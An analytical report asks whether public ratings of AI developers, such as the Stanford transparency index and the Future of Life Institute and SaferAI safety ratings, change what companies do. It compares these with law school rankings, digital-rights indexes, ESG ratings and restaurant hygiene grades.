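Half as many companies wrote their own reports in 2025 as in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Part of that gap exists because less open companies are less likely to write a report. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone could find, such as a log of changes to its model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller,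 so writing a report seems to add points beyond what more open companies would earn anyway.

Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its model's training data size, computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although its Llama 2 report had supplied several of its earlier answers. Each company had a new model by 2025 and did not repeat all its earlier disclosures for it. The index may therefore push a company to disclose information about one model, but the company has to be persuaded again for each new one.

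Commercial and legal pressure could explain why companies retreated. Wan and colleagues point to lawsuits over copyrighted training data and to the competitive value of computing power. Google told them that exact figures on computing power could help rivals work out its methods. In the 2024 results, the share of points that companies earned for giving outsiders access to training data, where the legal risks are high, had already fallen from 20% to 7%. The share rose from 17% to 51% for disclosures about computing power, and from 23% to 69% for policies on how their models should behave.

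The index still led companies to disclose new information in 2025. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did so. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed such measures, though the two groups are not the same. Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures.

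New law probably had little effect on these scores. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, appeared midway through the work on the 2025 edition. Companies that signed it scored 11 points higher on average than the rest, but they had only just signed, so most of the difference must already have existed. The next edition will be harder to interpret, because the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers aligned their indicators with the official template for that summary. If companies start to score better on training data, the law will be a more likely cause than the ratings.

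### Whether large developers only want to avoid a low rank

Wan and colleagues guess that large developers avoid a conspicuously low rank but don't seek a high one. They base this on five members of the Frontier Model Forum, which scored between 31 and 46. The scores over three years partly support the guess. Amazon came last in 2023 with 12 points, rose to 41 and then stayed about there. Among the six companies with scores in all three years, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025, which suggests that neither cared much about ranking at the top.

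But Meta's score fell by 29 points, and a company determined to avoid a low rank would be unlikely to let that happen. Meta stayed out of last place partly because xAI, Midjourney and Mistral scored even lower, which it could not have counted on in advance. The guess also fails for xAI, a leading developer outside the Forum, which submitted no report and tied for last place.

Shared business pressures, such as fear of lawsuits and of helping competitors, might explain the similar scores just as well as a wish to avoid a low rank. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. If each company's points had fallen at random across the list, they would have matched on about 51. Business pressures would also explain why the two companies withhold the same things, which a wish to avoid a low rank doesn't explain. Some of the overlap is due to indicators that are easy for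 every company.

The evidence is better for the claim that large developers have little to gain from a high score, because scores differ with the type of customer a company serves. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged 68. The seven that offer both a consumer app and paid access for software developers averaged 30. Business customers can inherit a developer's risks, and IBM appeals to that concern by advertising its models as trustworthy. But selling to businesses does not guarantee a high score, since Amazon scored 39.

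The researchers send each company a draft score before publication, so they already have data that could test whether large developers fear a low rank. In 2025, companies responded to the drafts by correcting or adding to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.7 points. If large developers fear a low rank, those with the lowest draft scores should add the most, and those that can tell they are safely in the middle should add little.

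### Grades and survey answers in FLI's index

FLI has published four editions of its index, in late 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The latest two are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators and eight companies.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered survey, December | Answered survey, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes |
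| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No | No |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | No |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the average dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. The top three companies' scores hardly changed, and OpenAI's downgrade from C+ to C reflects a fall of only 0.03. A change of reviewer could easily cause a fall that small. If four people grade a domain and a reviewer who is a full grade stricter replaces one of them, the company's overall score falls by about 0.04. Between the two editions, FLI's panel lost two of its eight members and gained one.

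The falls at the lower end are too large to dismiss in this way. To show where they came from, the next table gives the average score for each domain across the eight companies, with letter grades converted to points.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Information Sharing | 2.01 | 1.71 |
| Current Harms | 1.36 | 1.44 |
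| Safety Frameworks | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Existential Safety | 0.38 | 0.45 |

In July, FLI added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, on safety incidents and on military use. That domain's average rose slightly, so the new indicators do not explain the overall decline. The largest fall was in Risk Assessment, where FLI used the same six indicators both times. Either companies tested their newest models less thoroughly, or the reviewers had become stricter.

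Lower grades could reflect weaker safety work or stricter reviewers, and both explanations are plausible. FLI reports that no company ran a trial of how much its latest flagship model helps people cause harm, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. But FLI also gave reviewers more legal standards to compare the companies against. In December the evidence sheets mapped indicators to the EU Code of Practice. By July they also covered American state laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. FLI did not tell reviewers to grade by these laws, but a reviewer who has just read what a law requires may judge a company more harshly if its practices haven't changed since last year. New laws can therefore lower grades even while they push companies to improve.

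Participation in FLI's survey is a simpler measure of whether companies care about the index. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told Axios that there was little or no interest at first, and he takes the later responses as a sign that companies do care. Anthropic and Google DeepMind earned praise in December for completing the survey. But the number of companies responding has not grown since, with five of eight answering in December and five of nine in July. Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

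Meta's and xAI's overall scores moved in the same direction as their participation in the survey, with Meta's rising by 0.22 and xAI's falling by 0.52. Answering the survey counts towards the Information Sharing grade, so a company that stops answering can lose points without changing how it treats safety. On that grade, xAI fell from C to D, while Meta rose from D- to D+. Participation doesn't explain every change, though, because DeepSeek's overall score fell by 0.55 and it didn't answer the survey either time.

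FLI's advice to each company offers a more detailed check, since anyone can see whether the company later followed it. In its December edition, FLI advised Meta, among other things, to complete the survey and test its models more thoroughly. By July, Meta had answered the survey and run more tests. Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy soon, and had done so by July. FLI also urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies, but none of them had done so by July, when FLI repeated the advice. It also repeated its advice to OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable.

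Companies that did what FLI recommended may have had other reasons for doing so. SB 53 requires safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers, so Anthropic had a legal reason to put its whistleblowing policy in order. FLI itself links the fuller safety frameworks of five developers, including Meta and xAI, to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The average grade rose most in the Safety Frameworks domain.

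### Weaker pause pledges and better grades

Four developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause at danger thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In February 2026, in version 3 of its safety framework, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause regardless of what others do. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. FLI judges that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

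| Company | Safety Frameworks grade, December 2025 | Safety Frameworks grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's case is the clearest because it made its change between the two editions' evidence deadlines, and its grade went up. The reviewers knew about the change, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But they also considered its framework the most detailed of the nine companies', with outside reviews of its risk reports and a named officer in charge. Improvements like these can outweigh a dropped pledge to pause in a single grade, even though a pause could cost the company far more than they do. A steady or rising grade is therefore poor evidence that a company has kept its most expensive promises.

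Competition is the most likely reason for the retreat. Stelling and colleagues describe how several frameworks measure danger relative to other companies' models, so when one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules. The Frontier Model Forum has argued, by contrast, that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries paused at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped.

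Four of the best-known developers weakened their pledges during this period, even though the ratings were public throughout. Without the ratings, they might have weakened them further or sooner. But a poor grade causes a company only some embarrassment, while a pause could make it lose its place among the leaders, so the grades were unlikely to determine whether companies kept their pledges.

Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for dropping the pledge, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind changed other parts of their frameworks without clear justification. Public explanations make it easier for outsiders to judge whether a company has learned something or just given in to pressure. FLI now recommends that Anthropic restore its pledge, so later editions will show whether a direct request from a rater can get a company to reverse a decision this large.

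### SaferAI's scores and changes in wording

SaferAI based its first ratings, in October 2024, on all of a company's public documents, including research papers and technical reports. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the next round, in July 2025, which assessed only safety frameworks, using 65 criteria. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. But the two companies whose scores fell publish a lot of safety research, which no longer counted, so the drop doesn't show that their practices got worse.

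The July and December 2025 rounds make a fairer comparison because both scored frameworks on 65 criteria.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

No developer's score improved in those five months, though that is a short time to rewrite a company-wide policy. xAI lost points on several criteria because of two changes to its framework. In the February 2025 version, it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside experts fuller versions of its publications. It also replaced "would" with "may" elsewhere.

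Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer. An earlier version defined one danger threshold as AI research speeding up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, without a figure. The company's overall score stayed at 20%, perhaps because it also added harmful manipulation as a category of risk.

The order of events at xAI suggests a commercial motive, although Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may strengthen its internal practices while simplifying what it publishes. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August with Grok 4 already on sale, left the thresholds out.

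SB 53 may also encourage vague wording. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by making fewer firm promises. A rater that rewards firm promises creates the opposite incentive. If scores fall after the law takes effect, companies may have made their wording vaguer to avoid fines, without becoming less careful.

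A second sign of an effect would be companies copying one another. A company could score 54% by matching its rivals' best provisions, a level SaferAI calls the peer ceiling. If publishing the comparison leads companies to adopt those provisions, the median score should rise from December's 18% towards that ceiling in later rounds.

The gap between the median score and the ceiling should close first in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling was 75%. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and risk committees for decades, so AI companies could copy them. Yet only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive in charge of risk, and eight of the twelve companies scored zero. For analysing risks, the ceiling was only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. When SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both applied to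 safety frameworks, so regulation could explain a narrower gap in governance as easily as the ratings could.

### What a convincing comparison would need

To separate the effect of a rating from other changes over the same period, a researcher needs to compare rated systems with similar unrated ones. Two audits of face recognition software, which inspired Bommasani and colleagues, allow this comparison. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru found large differences in performance between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested those companies again and added Amazon and Kairos. The original three had reduced the differences considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had differences about as large as the original three had in 2017. A general improvement in the technology would have helped all five companies, so the first audit probably caused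 the reduction.

The same comparison gives a different result for the transparency index. In 2024 the eight companies that had a score from 2023 averaged about 58, and so did the six newcomers, so an earlier score seems to have made no difference by itself. But the newcomers had also been exposed to the index. Its 100 indicators had been public since 2023, and the newcomers answered the same questions in 2024 as the others. They had also volunteered, while Cohere and Inflection, which had scores from 2023, declined to take part again. Companies that the researchers had never contacted would make a better comparison group.

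Because there are so few large developers, it may be more practical to compare indicators than companies. Suppose a rater scores companies on two similar lists of indicators but publishes only one. Over a year, the average score rises from 40 to 58 on the published list and from 40 to 46 on the secret list. Companies were improving by about 6 points anyway, and the other 12 points are probably due to the rating. Now suppose the secret average instead falls from 40 to 34 because companies have moved staff to the published items. The difference between the two changes is now 24 points, so the rating looks twice as effective, although the companies have improved less overall. The rater should therefore report the change on each list and the difference between them.

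Stanford's researchers introduced 55 new indicators in 2025, and companies preparing their 2024 reports did not know what those would be. The researchers could apply these indicators to what companies had published in 2023 and 2024 to check whether openness increased on them too. If it did not, the rise in 2024 was mainly a response to the questionnaire.

FLI could separate changes in companies from changes in its panel by having each new reviewer also grade the previous edition's evidence. If the new reviewer gave that evidence lower grades than the earlier panel had, part of any later decline would be due to stricter grading. FLI already notes which of its indicators overlap with the EU Code of Practice or American state laws, so it could publish separate averages for the indicators these rules cover and those they don't. If only the average for the covered indicators rose, the rules would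 be the more likely cause, while a similar rise in both would make an effect of the index more plausible.

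## What raters and rated organisations say about the effects

Later scores can show that a company changed, but seldom why. The people involved may know. A manager can say whether a rating came up when the company set its budget, and a rater can say which companies replied. Both also have reasons to slant their accounts. Raters want their funders to believe that ratings work, and managers would usually rather describe an improvement as their own idea. Their accounts are most believable when they go against the speaker's interests, as when a manager admits to gaming a score or a rater admits that few people noticed it.

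### Law schools and their ranking

The most detailed interviews come from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. *Engines of Anxiety*, by the sociologists Espeland and Sauder, draws on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators. According to Inside Higher Ed, a paper from the same research used interviews with administrators at 75 law schools, conversations with dozens of prospective students and 15 years of admissions data. Law schools suited the research because there are few enough for a magazine to rank them all. Their leaders had also criticised the rankings from the start. Some deans who would not discuss the subject publicly agreed to talk anonymously.

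Espeland and Sauder's 2007 paper, *Rankings and Reactivity*, identifies two mechanisms by which the ranking changed the schools. One is the self-fulfilling expectation. Part of a school's score comes from a survey of its reputation among academics and lawyers. Few of them know most of the schools well, so they tend to rely on what they remember of earlier rankings, and a school's past position therefore influences its new one. Applicants follow the ranking too. A school that slips a few places may attract students with lower test scores, which then count against it in the next edition.

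The other mechanism is reducing varied qualities to a single number. One law school may train lawyers for local practice while another produces legal scholars, but a ranked list presents one as better than the other. A school that aims to admit promising students with low test scores can fall in the ranking for doing so. An index that grades a small French developer and Google DeepMind on the same indicators makes a similar comparison.

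Schools responded by shifting money to what the ranking counted. They offered scholarships to applicants with high test scores and sent brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey. Some also gamed the figures, for example by admitting weaker applicants as part-time students when the ranking counted only full-time students' scores. The magazine and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on reporting graduates' jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder doubted that this would stop the gaming, which he described as "a continual game" in an interview in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016).

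When a dean admits to gaming the ranking, that is good evidence that it happened, since a dean gains nothing by inventing it. Complaints about the ranking are weaker evidence. A dean who cuts a popular programme may find it convenient to blame a magazine, and one who already disliked rankings may overestimate their influence. Interviews also can't show how large an effect was. Schools competed for students with high test scores before anyone ranked them, so some of the scholarship money would have gone to those students anyway.

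AI developers are probably under less pressure than the law schools were. One ranking dominated legal education, and thousands of applicants used it to choose a school. Developers face several ratings that measure different things, and nobody has identified a large group of customers or job-seekers who follow any of them so closely. If such a group appeared, developers would probably respond as the law schools did, with more real changes and more gaming of the ratings.

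### A decade of ranking technology companies

Ranking Digital Rights is a closer parallel because it is a nonprofit that rates large technology companies. Rebecca MacKinnon, a writer and campaigner for internet freedom, founded it in 2013. Its first index, in 2015, scored eight internet and eight telecoms companies on how their policies affect users' privacy and freedom of expression. Several companies it has rated, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba, now also develop AI models. Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Theory of Change* presents the index as a roadmap for companies and a tool for other groups to pressure them.

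MacKinnon told DW Akademie (2018) that 17 of the 22 companies in the index had made changes in the previous year, and that many had done so "in direct response" to their results. RDR rated the same companies on the same 35 indicators both times, so the improvement cannot be due to a change in its questions.

The main example in Gutermuth's *Scaling research and impacting change* (2018) is data on how much content companies remove for breaking their rules. None of the companies published this data in 2015, but three had begun to by the 2017 index and four by the 2018 index. YouTube published a detailed report a few days before the 2018 index came out. Apple disclosed nothing in 2017 about how it responds to data breaches, but had disclosed some information by 2018.

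The order of events fits MacKinnon's account. RDR also shows companies their preliminary results and invites comments, so they learn which disclosures are missing before the public does. But RDR had no unranked companies for comparison, and MacKinnon herself mentioned another likely cause of change. The European Union's new data protection law, the GDPR, was about to take effect, and companies with users around the world were already adapting to it. Many of the disclosures the GDPR required resembled those RDR scored.

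MacKinnon also called publishing privacy policies "very low-hanging fruit". In some markets, companies did not publish theirs or showed them only to paying subscribers. She thought companies were vaguer about how they handle users' data because users wouldn't like the answer. A company could therefore gain points by publishing its policy without changing how it handles data.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of the 2018 index by Kogen (2024), an outside researcher. Kogen read RDR's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. She found that the index gave campaigners information that was easy to understand, newsworthy and adaptable to their own purposes. Bommasani and colleagues cite the study as a rare demonstration that an index had an impact,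 although they call it "notoriously difficult" to establish why companies change their behaviour.

Kogen's evidence is better than RDR's public claims because it includes internal documents, which staff wrote for purposes other than persuading a researcher. Because these documents came from the rater, they could show what RDR and a company told each other, but not what the company's managers said among themselves before changing a policy. The interviews could partly fill that gap, though a company that ignored the index would have had little reason to take part.

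Kogen's finding also suggests that other people need to use a rating for it to have an effect. For example, the campaign group Access Now wrote to 14 companies, calling on each to carry out one recommendation from RDR's scorecard. The letters gave each company something specific to answer, which a score on a website does not. The replies in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *access now calls on 14 big tech companies* vary in how far they engage with the results. VK, a Russian company, briefly referred to its existing reports on social and environmental issues. Kakao, a South Korean messaging company, described its internal processes for handling human rights problems. Meta discussed parts of its evaluation and said it was following up on some of the criteria.

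By 2025 RDR's own account was much less hopeful, reporting that the largest technology companies were stagnating and in some cases retreating (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025). Most scores had risen a little since 2022, but the highest, Microsoft's, was still 50%. Two companies had stopped publishing data on how they enforce their advertising rules. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) describes the overall picture as "concerning inertia". MacKinnon, who started RDR, was also a founding member of Global Voices, so this verdict is not independent, although it is unflattering to RDR.

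X, formerly Twitter, fell from first place to seventh, the largest fall in the history of RDR's index. RDR had last assessed the company just before Elon Musk bought it. Despite Twitter's many years at the top, it published less under Musk. Musk also founded xAI, which answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the second-latest edition but not the latest. Both companies disclosed less while they were being rated, though two companies linked to Musk can't establish a general rule.

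Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved most, which Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) attributed to a regulatory crackdown in China and pressure from international investors. This explanation is credible because RDR would have benefited from crediting its own index. The index may still have contributed, since RDR works with investors who use its data. All three companies still said nothing about government demands to remove content or hand over users' data, probably the riskiest subject for them to discuss.

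RDR's history is therefore some evidence that ratings lead companies to disclose more, especially when disclosure is easy and campaigners ask for it. It gives less reason to expect steady improvement, because the 2018 claims came from a year in which European law was also pushing companies to disclose more, and later gains were modest.

### A scorecard that few people noticed

AI Lab Watch shows that a rating with no organisation behind it can struggle to attract attention. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in 2024 without funding or an affiliation, after listing things developers could do to improve safety and checking whether they did them. The original plan depended on the site attracting attention. A few weeks before the launch, Stein-Perlman realised that it wouldn't, and published it mainly to find out whether the project was worth continuing.

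In reply to readers, the founder said a more popular version would need criteria that more people would agree with, a credible organisation to promote it, and well-known experts to do the scoring. The founder added that someone else would probably build one soon. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its index later that year, with a panel of experts and much of what the founder had described.

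Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch also sent questions directly to several developers, but failed to reach Microsoft. One question for Meta was whether any level of risk would make it stop releasing its models' weights, the files that let other people run them. One for Google DeepMind was what powers its various safety councils had. A week later, only one person had replied, in a personal capacity and without answering any of the questions.

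This is weak evidence that the companies didn't care. Stein-Perlman admitted to not trying hard to get answers, and a week is a short time for a large company to approve a public statement. One commenter thought that a question about Anthropic's obligations to its shareholders would be "a terrible idea to answer in writing" without consulting the legal department. By comparison, most of the companies Stanford's researchers contacted in 2024 took part in their transparency index, and just over half answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey. Those raters had well-known institutions behind them, which may partly explain the difference.

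Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic later responded with corrections and clarifications, including two pieces of information that had not been public, and Stein-Perlman raised the company's score from 45 to 48. The increase came at least partly from better information about what Anthropic already did, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the company changed its practices to raise its score. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then.

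The founder also acknowledged gaps in the scores. One reader suggested that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. The founder had the same impression but could not find objective criteria for scoring the difference from public information. A company with strong security could therefore get a low score even if the founder suspected it deserved a higher one.

Stein-Perlman no longer updates the site, so developers can't raise their scores by improving their practices, and any incentive it once gave them to do so is gone.

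### What companies say about themselves

Companies' public comments don't reliably show how much a rating matters to them. The law schools' leaders publicly criticised their ranking while their schools spent money trying to climb it. An AI developer might dismiss a poor grade but still assign someone to improve it, or praise the rater and do nothing more.

Companies are more willing to talk about favourable results. Kakao published a blog post about RDR's 2018 index that featured the indicators on which the company had led. Gutermuth cites this as an example of companies competing to be more transparent. The post shows that Kakao saw some value in a good result, but it doesn't show that the company had changed anything to get one.

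Wang and colleagues searched for public evidence that 16 AI companies had kept the voluntary safety promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

Several companies had published their own accounts of how they were keeping the promises, and some gave themselves more credit than the researchers did. Meta counted its public releases about its models' abilities and limitations towards its promise to share information with governments and other companies, but the researchers gave credit only for information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems, so it did not get the point either.

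The companies may have been honest in these disagreements, since the promises were vague and the two researchers who independently scored each item initially agreed on only about 76% of them. But a company that decides for itself what counts as keeping a promise will tend to choose a definition it can meet. Anthropic made its account easier to check by publishing a page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies but note that it doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

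The same caution applies when companies discuss ratings. If a developer says that a grade led it to adopt a new policy, a researcher would want to check whether a dated draft or meeting record shows that the policy was under way before the grade came out. If it was, the company may be crediting the rater out of politeness or in the hope of a better grade next time.

### First in the index and "not a safe AI company"

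In July 2026 Anthropic had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. On 18 November a large group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners declared the company "not a safe AI company" in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public.

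The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which publishes its own rankings of AI models, organised the statement. CAIS says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that the statement was meant to challenge the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct before the company first sold shares to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the statement appeared a day before trading was due to begin. The signatories included people who want AI development to stop and others who want it to go as fast as possible.

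The Future of Life Institute's index placed Anthropic first in July. Four months later, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, its president, Anthony Aguirre, and its chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, were among the signatories of a statement that Anthropic was unsafe.

The two judgements are compatible. Anthropic's grade was the best of the nine but only a C+, and its grade for existential safety, the domain closest to the statement's complaint about self-improving AI, was lower still. An outside panel decided the grades, so the institute's leaders were free to disagree with them. But someone who remembered only that Anthropic came first could easily have taken the index as an endorsement, which the people running it did not intend.

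If the statement is right about branding, ranking first could help a developer attract investors and staff even when every developer's grade is poor. A rater could reduce this risk by showing how far each company is from an A as prominently as it shows their order. There is no direct evidence of how many investors or employees, if any, have chosen Anthropic because of the index.

Constantin lists three charges that CAIS made in support of the statement: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its promise to pause development regardless of what competitors do, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The index also covers this promise, but its reviewers raised the grade for Anthropic's safety framework even though the company had dropped it. The signatories treated the dropped promise as a reason to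 reject the company's claim to be safe. The statement says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is hard to reconcile with the company's long public explanation of the change.

The statement also creates different incentives from a rating. Anthropic can try to improve its grade by following the institute's advice, but the signatories set no conditions for withdrawing their criticism. Anthropic therefore has no specific criteria to game, but it also has less reason to make any particular improvement. A researcher could not measure the statement's effect from changes in Anthropic's share price, because the shares had not yet begun trading.

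Anthropic had responded to similar criticism two months earlier, when a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company as saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its safety framework. Its first place in the index is consistent with its claim about safeguards, but ranking above competitors doesn't rebut the criticism that the whole industry's safeguards are too weak.

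## Natural experiments on ratings in other industries

A natural experiment can sometimes show what a company would have done without a rating, which later scores and people's own accounts cannot. In a natural experiment, an outside event exposes one group to a rating but not a similar group, and researchers compare the two. The audits of face recognition software came close to this, but nobody has done it for AI safety ratings. Researchers have done it for polluters, restaurants, heart surgeons and governments. Car-safety engineers also ran a more direct check by crashing the side of the car that their rating had not covered.

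### Environmental ratings and toxic emissions

KLD Research & Analytics was an early rater of companies' social and environmental conduct, and its customers were investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. In the early 2000s it abruptly expanded its coverage from several hundred American companies to a few thousand. It added companies because they belonged to broader stock-market indexes, so when a company was first rated had little to do with how it had behaved.

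Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, compared companies that got a poor environmental rating with companies that didn't. They measured performance by toxic emissions, which American factories must report to the government, so a company couldn't improve its measured performance just by writing a new policy. The companies with poor ratings later improved more than the others. The difference came mainly from heavily regulated industries and from companies that still had cheap ways to pollute less.

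However, unusually dirty companies may get cleaner even without a poor rating. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that KLD's environmental "concerns", its marks against a company, summarised the company's past record fairly well. A company would therefore tend to get a poor rating after a few bad years, some of them caused by bad luck that was unlikely to last.

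Sharkey and Bromley's study of the same expansion, described in Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, is less open to this objection. They followed every company that KLD added between 2001 and 2004, along with companies that stayed unrated. Getting a rating prompted companies to cut their emissions whether the rating was good or bad. Unrated companies also cut theirs as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries, perhaps because managers expected to be rated too. A comparison group that also responds to the ratings makes their effect look smaller than it is. Newcomers to Stanford's transparency index may have caused the same problem, because they had seen its questions in advance.

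CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that favourable ratings led companies to act less responsibly afterwards. Managers may have felt they could relax, or worried that shareholders would think they were spending too much on good works. Most low scorers in the Future of Life Institute's index have recently fallen further behind the high scorers, whereas they should be catching up if poor ratings lead companies to improve and good ones let them slip.

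### Investors moved more than companies did

KLD's ratings were a forerunner of today's ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, by Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, examines whether investors respond when such a rating changes, and whether companies then behave differently. It covers nearly 4,000 American companies and more than 4,500 changes that MSCI, a financial data company, made to their ratings between 2013 and 2020. Companies whose ratings stayed the same served as the comparison.

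According to figures quoted by FaithInvest, an organisation for religious investors, ESG funds' ownership of a company was on average 13.1% lower two years after a downgrade and 17.1% higher two years after an upgrade. Share returns fell by up to 3.8% after a downgrade and rose by up to 2.6% after an upgrade. But of five major ratings, only MSCI's could explain what these funds held, and the funds adjusted gradually, over up to two years. Berg and colleagues conclude that fund managers use the ratings mainly to comply with their funds' ESG mandates and don't treat a change as news about the company.

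The companies themselves changed much less. Their capital spending showed no effect over two years, and their ESG practices improved only in governance.

Whatever led MSCI to downgrade a company, such as a scandal, could also have driven investors away. A comparison of companies just above and just below the cut-off between two MSCI grades would be more convincing, since which side they land on is largely luck. But the possibility of another cause mostly weakens the evidence about investors. A scandal would also give a company its own reasons to reform, so the lack of much reform is striking.

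Investors who follow a rating can also end up funding companies for their promises rather than their performance. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) distinguishes companies' aspirations to be sustainable from their performance. An early version found that the improvements companies promised were still missing as much as 15 years later. Funds that favoured high ratings were therefore buying shares in companies that performed poorly on sustainability, which made funding cheaper for companies that inflated their ratings. AI safety frameworks also consist largely of promises.

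### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county required restaurants to display their hygiene grades in their windows, starting on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. The rule therefore gave the public more information while leaving the inspections much as they were.

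In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Restaurants' revenue, which had not responded to hygiene scores before, was now 5% higher with an A than with a B. The fall in admissions was the main evidence that hygiene had improved. Inspectors could have raised the scores just by marking more generously, but that would not have reduced admissions.

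Jin and Leslie used two comparison groups for hospital admissions, the rest of California and patients with digestive disorders not caused by food. Their study became the standard example of a grade that works. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the study's finding on illness in 61% of the debates that later researchers identified.

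Those researchers were Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, who published *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* in 2019. They had assumed the result was right and wanted to build on it with a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. But hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect in a trial. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected five times as much hospital data and decades of reports of the illnesses themselves.

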